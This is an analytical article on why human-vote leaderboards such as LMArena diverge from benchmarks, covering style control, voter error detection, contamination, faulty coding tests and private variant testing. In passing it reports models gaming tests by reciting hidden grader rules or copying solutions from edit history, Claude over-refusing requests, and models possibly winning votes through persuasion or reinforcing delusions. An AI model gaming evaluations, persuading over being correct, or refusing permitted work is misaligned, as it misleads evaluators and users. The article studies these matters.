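In 2024 the adjustment lowered two small models and raised Anthropic's. The ranks below include ties, so several models could share sixth place.

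| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6th → 11th | 4th → 11th |
| Grok-2 mini | 6th → 18th | 5th → 13th |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6th → 4th | 2nd → 1st |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16th → 10th | 14th → 7th |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6th → 6th | 4th → 3rd |

LMSYS found that length mattered far more than formatting. When it left length out of the formula, the weight for lists was 0.111, and adding length cut this to 0.031. Much of the apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for longer answers, which tend to contain more lists.

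Style was also not the only reason GPT-4o mini did so well. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an AI newsletter article, reviews its battles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mini had a distinctive style with many lists and line breaks, but Claude also refused slightly too many requests. Refusals are usually short, so the length term can absorb some of the votes Claude lost by refusing. Style control would then raise Claude's rating to compensate for a fault that has little to do with style.

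In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the models' replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies won 64% of their battles against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which LMArena attributes to users who ask the model to insult them for fun. Adding emoji and tone to the adjustment lowered Grok 3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7.

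Length still had by far the largest weight, at 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone and close to zero for emoji. These figures provide no evidence that emojis win votes by themselves.

Tone is also hard to separate from content, as LMArena's examples show. The reply it uses to illustrate a "very negative" tone correctly states that Egypt has never crossed the Golden Gate Bridge. Its example of a "negative" tone answers a riddle incorrectly, saying that a girl has seven sisters when she has one. Voters who rejected the second reply may have done so more because of the wrong answer than the tone.

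Other voting sites have adopted style control. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes it, and the French government's site, Compar:IA, applies it by default.

### Evidence from 137,000 French votes

Compar:IA opened in October 2024 and works much like Arena. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive Compar:IA votes on French conversations, with most of the analysis covering 116 models. They measured only the text that a user could see when voting. They also measured more features than Arena does, including readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary. They calculated variety of vocabulary as the share of distinct words in each stretch of 50, averaged over the answer, so it hardly depends on the answer's total length.

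The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rise when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than the other answer. The last column uses the 127,092 votes for which every measurement is available.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
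| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

Most of the formatting figures shrink from left to right because long answers tend to have headers, lists and bold text together. The fit splits their combined effect among them, and the split changes with each feature that Zilinskas and colleagues add. The figures for bold text and varied vocabulary shrink least, while the figure for lists ends up indistinguishable from zero. The vocabulary result may partly reflect subject matter, since specialised answers use more distinct terms.

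None of these effects is large in a single battle. Between two equal models, 11% higher odds means 52.6% of the votes. But a model that uses a lot of bold has this advantage in nearly every battle, and many models have similar ratings, so a small change in rating can move it many places. Adjusting for formatting alone moves Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th, although the adjusted and raw ratings correlate at 0.985. Adjusting for length and language as well lowers the correlation to 0.931 and moves 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

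Two of the models that change rank also had lower Arena ratings than their benchmark scores would suggest. The full adjustment raises o4-mini by 28 places, closer to its position on benchmarks, but lowers gpt-oss-120b by 48 places, further from its benchmark position.

### Does style control bring votes closer to benchmarks?

Zilinskas and colleagues tested this directly by comparing three versions of the French ranking with seven benchmarks. For each benchmark they used the same models all three times:

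| Benchmark | Models | Raw votes | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

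Adjusting for formatting lowers the rank correlation with all seven benchmark measures. The declines are too small to show that the adjustment worsens agreement, and they are not independent, because many of the same models appear in several comparisons. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.08 to +0.05, so the adjustment is unlikely to raise the correlation by more than about 0.05. The raw correlation is 0.72, so even an increase of that size would leave most of the disagreement unexplained.

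The full adjustment, which also removes differences in length and vocabulary, lowers the correlation with the index by 0.08. The interval for this change runs from −0.20 to just above zero. If the decline is real, more capable models tend to write longer answers with more varied vocabulary, so removing those features also removes some information about ability.

In *RSI Arena*, the correlation between benchmark progress and votes fell only from 0.73 to 0.72. Voters strongly favoured long answers, so a large effect of style had a good chance of showing up.

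The default ratings on Arena's text board appear to be style-controlled. If they are, the late-2026 gaps between Arena and the benchmarks also remain after adjusting for style, and GPT-5.2's 13th place among 14 models can't be explained by voters wanting longer or more heavily formatted answers alone. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control, so anyone can repeat the French comparison with Arena's much larger set of votes.

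Individual cases can give a different impression. On Compar:IA's public board in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th, which looks like a successful correction to someone who already expects GPT-5.3 to be the better model. But the same switch widened the disagreement between the board and ECI on two Gemini models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an ECI of 154.9, fell from 15th to 27th, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an ECI of 140.3, fell only from 5th to 12th.

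Controlling for formatting slightly raised the agreement between the French ranking and four versions of Arena's ranking. The largest rise, from 0.70 to 0.77, was with Arena's style-controlled ranking for French. All four increases could be due to chance, but they would make sense if the two sites' users both care about content but differ in their taste for formatting.

### Bias or merit?

These results are hard to interpret because length and structure can be part of a good answer. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes the answer both longer and more likely to be right. Style control can't separate the effect of length from the effect of correctness. Under the 2024 weights, a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than its rivals' loses about 43 points, whether the extra text is padding or a step that the rivals left out.

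Some of the French evidence suggests that voters reward completeness. One standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among answers of below-average length, but by only 6.3% among longer answers. Extra length would presumably stop mattering to voters once an answer was complete, unless they simply liked long answers. The worst-rated model in *RSI Arena*, which gave very short answers, also fits this pattern.

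Formatting also helps more on tasks that call for it. Code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13.1% on coding requests and lowered them by 6.1% on writing tasks. These figures are rough because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests by keyword and never validated the categories. They also cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they had read, so an answer with good headings may be a better answer.

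Other results look more like a bias toward appearance. In conversations with a single question, one standard deviation more bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by 15.8%. In longer conversations it raised them by only 3.1%, while the effect of varied vocabulary hardly changed. Voters may judge by appearance until they have seen how a model handles a correction or a follow-up question. But users choose whether to continue, so the difference may instead arise because those who do have different questions or pay closer attention from the start.

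Inferring why people voted as they did doesn't settle the matter either. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used GPT-4o to infer the reasons behind 18,319 older Arena votes, often with more than one reason per vote. GPT-4o named clarity in 48% of cases, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and concision in 15%. Good structure and greater length can provide clarity and thoroughness, the two most common reasons. Fifty people who were shown some of the battles chose GPT-4o's explanation more than 70% of the time, but they were also guessing about someone else's vote, so their agreement shows only that the reasons are plausible.

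### Same content, different style

An experiment could separate style from content by showing randomly chosen voters either a plain or a formatted version of an answer, with the same words in both. Any difference in votes would then come from the formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and markdown, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommend the same kind of test.

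If bold text alone wins 52.6% of the votes between otherwise identical answers, Lee's rule of thumb gives a requirement of 2.63/0.026², or about 3,900 decisive votes. Compar:IA collected 35 times as many for the French study.

Some existing experiments come close to isolating the effect of style. In *Style Over Substance*, crowd workers, experts and language models rated answers with deliberate flaws. Because Wu and Aji chose the flaws, they could compare how heavily evaluators penalized factual errors and other faults, and they report a "concerning bias" in the ratings of answers with factual errors. LMSYS also changed style on purpose when it tested more detailed answers on Arena-Hard, but the judges were language models and the content changed too.

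Length is harder to test than formatting because making an answer longer also changes its content. A researcher could add only repetition and filler to see whether voters reward length for its own sake, then add only relevant facts instead and compare how much each change raises voters' preference for the answer.

Even with a clean result, whether to adjust a ranking for style would depend on what the ranking is for. Suppose voters prefer the formatted version of identical content by a wide margin. A developer who wants to know which model reasons best should remove that preference from the ranking, but a company choosing a model for its customers might want to keep it, because those customers will read the answers. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which is a sensible compromise.

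### Do voters notice mistakes?

A preference for pleasant style would matter less if voters reliably rejected wrong answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, examined whether they do using PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described what they wanted from AI and then chatted with language models. The most common request was truthfulness, which 49% of participants mentioned.

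The researchers fact-checked 50 randomly drawn conversations, spending up to 30 minutes on each claim. Twelve responses contained factual claims, and nine of these had at least one error. In two cases, the user chose the answer with the most mistakes.

Two cases show that this happens, but they are too few to show how often. If the 12 responses with factual claims are the right denominator, the rate is 17%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 48%. Most of the mistakes were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book attributed to a real author, and few people would spot them without looking them up.

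Voters' own knowledge made a large difference to how they judged answers. One user, an expert on Italian comics, questioned the model until it invented something. Another asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda. A model can therefore lose votes for being right, and averaging more votes won't fix this if many voters share the same mistaken belief.

Most of the conversations had no factual claims to check, because people wanted recommendations, emotional support or opinions. This limits how much careless voting can distort the ratings, though the effect could still be noticeable. Suppose a quarter of questions depend on facts, and the more accurate of two models would win 70% of those votes if people checked. If the models are otherwise equal, checking would raise the more accurate model's share of all votes from 50% to 55%, a lead of about 35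 Elo points.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also warn that if developers train on votes like these, users who pick an answer with more errors may unknowingly make later models less truthful. This could happen even if nearly all of those users would say they want truthfulness.

### Do ratings reward persuasion?

If voters miss errors, a model could win votes by being persuasive instead of correct. One argument from an online forum is that this may already have raised Arena's ratings. It starts from a straight line fitted to the ratings of earlier leading models:

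expected rating = 159.42 × release date in years − 321,514.88

The line rises by about 159 points a year, and the leading models of mid-2025 all scored above it. GPT-5 at high effort had 1,442 points, against a predicted 1,406, and DeepSeek's R1 had 1,418, against 1,375. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gap, with 1,455 against 1,384. A model with a 71-point lead over another wins about 60% of the votes between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 also did badly in tests of whether a model reinforces a user's delusions, which is why the argument's author suspects that persuasion explains the gap.

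The author offers several other explanations:

- The original line rested on few leading models, and the true trend may be a curve.
- Models that reason before answering may have started a faster trend.
- Arena changed its methods, so old and new ratings may not be comparable.

All three fit the evidence at least as well, because even models without a poor record on delusions were above the line. The size of the gap also depends on the release date used. The prediction of 1,384 is for mid-June 2025, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was already on Arena in early April, when the line predicts about 1,350.

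Leading models' ratings are no longer rising faster than expected, so there is no longer an excess for persuasion to explain. According to Arena, Gemini 4 Argon joined the text board on September 30, 2026, and the line predicts 1,590 points for that date. In November it had 1,520, about as far below the line as Gemini 2.5 Pro had been above it.

Persuasion could still affect which of two current models gets more votes. Researchers could test this by comparing models of similar age and benchmark score to see whether those that defend wrong answers most convincingly have higher ratings.

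## Do contamination and tuning to the test explain the disagreement?

Contamination and tuning can greatly change an individual model's standing, but there is little evidence that they cause most of the disagreement between votes and benchmarks. Some models have clearly memorised test questions, and two popular coding tests contain many faulty tasks. Large developers have also privately tested many variants on Arena and learned from voters' questions. These problems change the order of models only when they help some more than others, and the best-documented cases cover only a handful of models.

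### How leaked questions raise a score

Suppose a model can answer a share a of a benchmark's questions without help, and its training data contained a share c of them. If it memorised all the leaked answers, its expected score is:

score = a + c(1 − a)

Leaked questions raise a model's score only if the model would otherwise have missed them. If 14% of the questions leaked, a model with a true score of 80% would get about 83%, and one with a true score of 50% would get 57%. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 26, but the order would stay the same. To match an uncontaminated model that scores 80%, a model with a true score of 75% would need to have memorised a fifth of the test.

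Estimates of how much of MMLU is contaminated depend heavily on the method used. Meta's 2023 audit of Llama 2 found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026). In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) flagged 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions by looking for matching text, and estimated that contamination added 3.0 to 5.4 percentage points to scores, depending on the category. But when they hid a word or an answer option and asked six frontier models to fill it in, 72.5% of the same questions showed signs of memorisation. Because the results vary so much by method, the figures from 2023 and 2026 don't establish a trend.

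A cleaner way to measure the effect is to train the same model with and without the leak. Singh (2026) did this in *LeakScale* with Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, using 2,048 new Python and SQL tasks. Each task had four possible answers, and the right one depended on an arbitrary fact that the task didn't reveal. Singh trained two copies of each model, gave each copy the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared the two copies' answers to each task.

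Seeing the fact in training raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from about 25%, the level expected from guessing. The gain was almost unchanged when Singh reworded the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points remained when Singh also changed the structure of the data or code. Rewording old questions is therefore a poor way to remove the effect of a leak. The size of the gain doesn't carry over to real benchmarks, though, because a capable model can solve most of their questions without a leak, and Singh repeated each training record 32 times.

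### How researchers detect contamination

Searching the training data would be the obvious check, but few developers publish theirs, and exact matching misses paraphrases and translations. Researchers therefore mostly test the finished model:

- They write new questions that match the old ones in subject and difficulty. A model that memorised the old questions should do worse on the new ones, provided the new ones aren't harder by accident.
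- They use questions published after the model's training data ends, which LiveCodeBench's dates make possible. Such questions stay clean only until later models train on them.
- They look for test questions and answers that a model writes out without having been shown them. This is the most direct evidence of a leak, but it doesn't reveal how many points the leak was worth.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests whether four base models reproduce answers from 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one more question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, including a typo in one of them. It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval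 and less than 1% of GSM8K.

The researchers then recalculated the average scores with every reproduced question marked wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 (1st) | 68.6 (4th) |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 (2nd) | 75.0 (3rd) |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 (3rd) | 78.6 (1st) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 (4th) | 76.5 (2nd) |

The adjustment is harsh because it gives no credit for questions that the model could have answered anyway. On GSM8K it cuts ERNIE's score from 91% to 17%. Yet the published figures imply that ERNIE solved about 86% of the GSM8K questions it did not reproduce, compared with 92% of those it did. On HumanEval it solved all six problems it did not reproduce. Either ERNIE had also memorised questions that the strict matching rule missed, or it could have solved most of the questions without the leaked answers. In the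 second case, the leak added about 5 points to its GSM8K score, and ERNIE might not belong in last place.

Base models don't compete on Arena, so these results don't directly explain a gap between benchmarks and votes. The evidence on finished assistants is less direct. The same researchers repeated a test called MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

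These drops are consistent with over-tuning, in which a developer trains a model on material similar to a test without using its actual questions. They would also appear if the changes made the tasks harder. Kimi stayed ahead on both versions, so a large drop does not necessarily change the ranking.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also seemed to have learned rules that only the hidden tests contained. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave the exact vocal range that the hidden test required for each part, although the task mentioned none. These ranges could be a good guess, since music textbooks give conventional ones, but the model stated hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An earlier audit also found that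 K3.1 kept following a hidden rule after someone edited the task to contradict it, which is hard to explain by guessing.

### Faulty tasks and saturated tests

A benchmark can also misrank models that have never seen it, if its tests reject correct answers. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

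- 49 had tests that insisted on unstated details. One expected a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task never mentioned.
- 26 had tests for features that the task didn't request. One described a single bug, but its tests also covered two others.
- 7 had other faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for its model. The 82 known faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. A model without inside knowledge that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. The record had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months, so the best models were already close to that limit.

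The audit also found contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, and Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI didn't publish a rate for each model, so the results don't show which model gained most from contamination.

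A leak helps especially on a faulty task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included, from memory, the software version that had introduced it. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as the record score had risen in six months.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Automated agents, with a researcher making the final decision, counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and experienced engineers counted 249 (34.1%). An independent audit described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

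Some faults in SWE-bench Pro lower scores, because overly strict tests and vague or misleading instructions make good programs fail. Others raise scores, because tests that check too little let incomplete programs pass. The agents counted roughly 170 tasks with faults that lower scores. A model that failed all of these and passed everything else would score about 77%, but the best score had reached 80.3%. Some models must therefore have passed tasks that would reject many correct solutions, by luck, by guessing the hidden requirement or by finding the answer.

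The research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June, after finding that some models copied the solution from a project's edit history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, replacing it with DeepSWE raised OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, from 65 points to 76, past Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Voters already place OpenAI's models lower than benchmarks do, so replacing a faulty test can widen the disagreement. DeepSWE may have its own problem, since scores on it fell when MaxxBench changed the tasks.

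Saturation occurs when the best models score so close to a test's maximum that it can hardly separate them. ERNIE's original 100% on HumanEval and MiMo's 98.8% differ by only two problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a score of 81% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so leading models with scores a point apart are effectively tied. Saturation makes ranks near the top erratic and lowers correlations. But it doesn't systematically favour one company, so it doesn't explain a large gap across several benchmarks, such as GPT-5.2's, well.

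### Private testing on Arena

Developers can also tune models to voters. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million Arena battles involving 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclose this. The researchers found that Arena let companies test unreleased variants under code names and publish only the score of the version they chose to release. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 such variants on the main board and Google had 10. The researchers found none from academic groups.

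Testing many variants raises the published rating even if all of them are equally good. Each measured rating equals the true rating plus a random error, and picking the highest tends to pick a lucky error:

expected rating of the best variant = true rating + m × standard error

The multiplier m grows slowly with the number of variants. For ten equally good variants it is 1.54, assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution. The table shows the expected gain in rating points for two standard errors:

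| Variants tested | m | Gain if the standard error is 11 | Gain if the standard error is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

A standard error of 11 roughly matches the results of an experiment by Singh and colleagues, who entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with margins of error of about 20 points each, and four other models ranked between them. Chance could easily produce a 17-point difference, but a company that could publish only the higher score would still benefit from it.

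Real variants also differ in quality. Suppose the true ratings of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measured rating has a standard error of 11. The highest measured rating will be about 35 points above the average, on average. About 27 of those points reflect a higher true rating, and the other 8 are luck. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that luck alone probably doesn't explain. Most of the benefit of private testing may therefore come from finding the variant that voters really prefer. Whether that makes the published model more useful depends on what voters are responding to.

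### Learning from voters' questions

A company whose model takes part in a battle can also see what users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data on Arena and Google's received 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. A company's share grew when it tested private variants and when Arena showed its models more often. On their busiest days, models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for a model from the small company Reka.

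Past Arena questions are valuable to a developer because some of them are asked again in later months, even though users can type anything they like. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-question conversations that Arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut the data by 20% on average. Of the questions asked in December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

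To measure what such data is worth, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. The training differed only in how much of the data came from Arena battles. They then compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, using GPT-4o as the judge, and tested it on MMLU:

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
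| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while MMLU fell slightly. Singh and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting, in which a model improves at one kind of test without improving in general. That is plausible, but MMLU is a weak control because it mostly measures knowledge acquired in pretraining, which chat training rarely improves. The score might have stayed flat even if the model had become much better at answering real requests. Everyday requests from a different site would have been a fairer control. *RSI Arena* found a similar pattern with human voters in its second stage, but it was also unclear how much of that gain reflected usefulness.

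Singh and colleagues also criticise how Arena retires models. They counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. Models with downloadable weights were retired slightly more often than closed ones. A retired model keeps a rating based on older questions, even though the mix of questions changes over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four invented models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. The simulated models had extreme strengths and weaknesses, so the effect on the real leaderboard is probably smaller.

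### Arena's reply and later changes

Arena published a reply that disputes several of these claims:

| Claim | Arena's reply | How well the reply holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Open models receive little of the data (Arena quotes 8.8%). | The true share is 40.9%. | The two sides mostly count different things. Singh and colleagues' figures are 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for other models with open weights, or 38.6% together. |
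| Private testing can add about 100 points. | The simulation used an arbitrary spread. The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades with new votes. | The reply is convincing about luck. It doesn't settle whether selecting for voters' tastes makes a model better. |
| Identical models received different scores. | Their margins of error overlap. | This is correct, but choosing the higher score still introduces a bias. |
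| A few companies had special access. | Any developer may test variants if there is capacity, and the policy has been public since March 2024. Arena helped Cohere test nine models. | The rule was open to all, but its use was very unequal. |
| Arena data can improve performance by 112%. | The experiment used Arena-Hard and a language model as judge, not Arena's voters. | This is correct. The gain in real votes could be smaller or larger. |
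| Large companies' models appear more often. | Arena deliberately shows the best models more often, to improve the user's experience. | The reply accepts the fact and defends the reason. |

The dispute over 100 points arises partly because Singh and colleagues report the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. The first figure would require the measured ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. Both are far above the sampling error of a typical Arena rating.

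Arena is right that the effect of luck shrinks as votes accumulate, but it takes many votes. If the site pools votes from before and after release, a model chosen on 3,000 votes with an 11-point bias would still have a bias of about 7 points after 2,000 new ones. A bias of that size hardly affects the overall ranking, but it could change a model's place among the closely matched leaders.

Arena later addressed some of the criticisms. In July 2025, it strengthened its existing filter for over-repeated prompts. In September, it added a "preliminary" label for models that had been tested anonymously, which it removes once a model has received enough votes after release. Under its policy at that time, Arena still showed higher-rated models more often (LMArena, 2025). By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) described sampling as "typically uniform", with some extra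 exposure for new and leading models.

The same policy lets a company publish a score shortly before a model's release, but only if it confirms in writing that the tested and released models are identical. This rule would have applied to Llama 4 Maverick, whose tested and released versions differed. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

Arena has not adopted the proposals that would limit selection directly. Singh and colleagues suggested that it publish every variant's score and limit testing to, for example, three variants at a time. In October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allowed companies to test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model from testing. Arena has a financial interest here because it sells evaluations to model developers, among others. It also argues that feedback before release helps companies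 build better models, which may well be true.

### What each cause predicts

The causes leave different traces. A positive rank gap means that voters place a model lower than the benchmark does:

| Cause | Expected rank gap | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination or over-tuning to a test | Positive | The model's score falls more than its rivals' scores on new or changed questions. |
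| Faulty tasks | Positive or negative | The gap shrinks when someone repairs or removes the tasks. |
| Saturation | Small and erratic, mainly among the leaders | A harder test of the same skill produces a different order. |
| Tuning to voters | Negative | The model gains votes without improving on unrelated tests. |
| Lucky selection | Slightly negative | The rating drifts down as new votes arrive. |

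The experiments above test parts of this table on small groups of models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* covers four base models and three finished assistants but doesn't compare them with votes. Singh and colleagues' training experiment covers three versions of one model. Neither can show whether models with larger leaks also have larger rank gaps.

OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified is a rough test of whether contamination explains the disagreement, and it suggests that contamination alone does not. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced material from the benchmark. Among the 14 models compared earlier, GPT-5.2's rank gap was +7, but Claude's was −3 and Gemini's was 0. GPT-5.2 may have memorised more than the other two, and the probe used its chat version. Still, seeing some of the answers isn't enough to produce a large positive gap, especially on an index that combines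 many benchmarks.

A stronger test would use models that have both an Arena rating and benchmark scores. Researchers would measure how far each model's score drops from old questions to new ones of equal difficulty, then check whether the models with the largest drops also have the most positive rank gaps. If the true correlation between score drop and rank gap were 0.4, they would need about 47 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. They would also have to compare models of similar ability, because weaker models gain more from the same leak.

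Without such a test, we can't tell from the rank gap alone what caused it. A model that ranks 5th on a benchmark and 15th with voters may have memorised the test, but voters may instead dislike its style, or it may have abilities that a short chat doesn't reveal. The gap could also come from other models, if ten rivals overtook it by tuning their answers to voters' tastes.

A small gap between a model's benchmark and Arena ranks can be just as misleading. A company that trains on leaked questions and also releases the variant that scores best on Arena can raise both ranks. The tests and votes would then appear to agree, although both ranks would be too high.

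## Do votes capture usefulness that benchmarks miss?

Votes cover many kinds of help that benchmarks leave out, but there is little evidence that they predict real usefulness better than benchmarks do. In the most direct experiment, people chose between two plans for solving a problem and picked the more helpful one barely more often than they would have by chance. Votes do better at predicting which coding assistant programmers choose in their own editors. Usefulness also varies from person to person, and Arena's voters have become harder to satisfy over time.

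### The case for votes

A benchmark can include only tasks that its designers know how to score. A voter who asks for help with a resignation letter knows what the letter is for and can judge the whole answer, including its tone.

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 24,069 conversations with models that search the web, from 11,650 users in 136 countries. Only 19.3% of the prompts asked for a fact. The others mostly asked for things like recommendations, analysis, explanations or guidance. SimpleQA and BrowseComp, the usual tests for such models, consist of factual questions, so they resemble only about a fifth of these prompts.

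The votes also reflected whether a model could search the web when that ability was useful. When the researchers entered a model without web access, it did worse than the searching models on these questions. In Arena's ordinary text chat, a model with web access did about as well overall as one without, and better when users wanted to look up a fact. A test about recent events would probably detect this difference too, so these results don't show that votes are the better measure.

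### Who votes, and what do they ask?

Arena's voters are not representative of the people who use language models. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted the prompts behind 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 into 400 topics. About 30% concerned programming or AI, which the researchers attribute to the many developers among the voters. The rest included fiction, travel, health, law and accounting.

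Some prompts are poor tests of which model is more useful. More than 1,000 were greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of these battles. Another 205 asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a well-known trick question. These prompts make up less than 1% of the votes, so they can't distort the ratings much.

A small group of voters also has a large influence. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed Arena's log of 1.8 million battles from May 2023 to August 2024. The votes came from about 492,000 network addresses, an average of fewer than four per address. The most active 1% of addresses cast 22% of the votes in the researchers' main sample.

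Professional work usually involves much larger tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, takes its tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Its 220 public tasks would take an expert a median of 2.3 hours each.

GDPWorks, a newer set of 83 tasks, adds 36 occupations, including bioinformatics scientists and purchasing managers. Its tasks take an expert a median of four hours and come with a median of six reference files, according to *Joules-to-GDP* (2026). By comparison, the average prompt in Search Arena was 57 words long, and fewer than a quarter of the conversations went beyond one question. A model could answer short questions like these very well and still do poorly on half a day's work with several files.

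### What would count as evidence?

To show that votes capture usefulness that benchmarks miss, researchers need to measure usefulness separately from both, for example by the time a model saves an accountant or the share of students who solve a problem with its help. Votes would then have to predict this measure better than the benchmarks do, or improve predictions based on the benchmarks alone.

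A partial correlation measures the second possibility. Let U be the outcome, V the votes and B the benchmark:

partial r = (r_UV − r_UB × r_VB) / √((1 − r_UB²)(1 − r_VB²))

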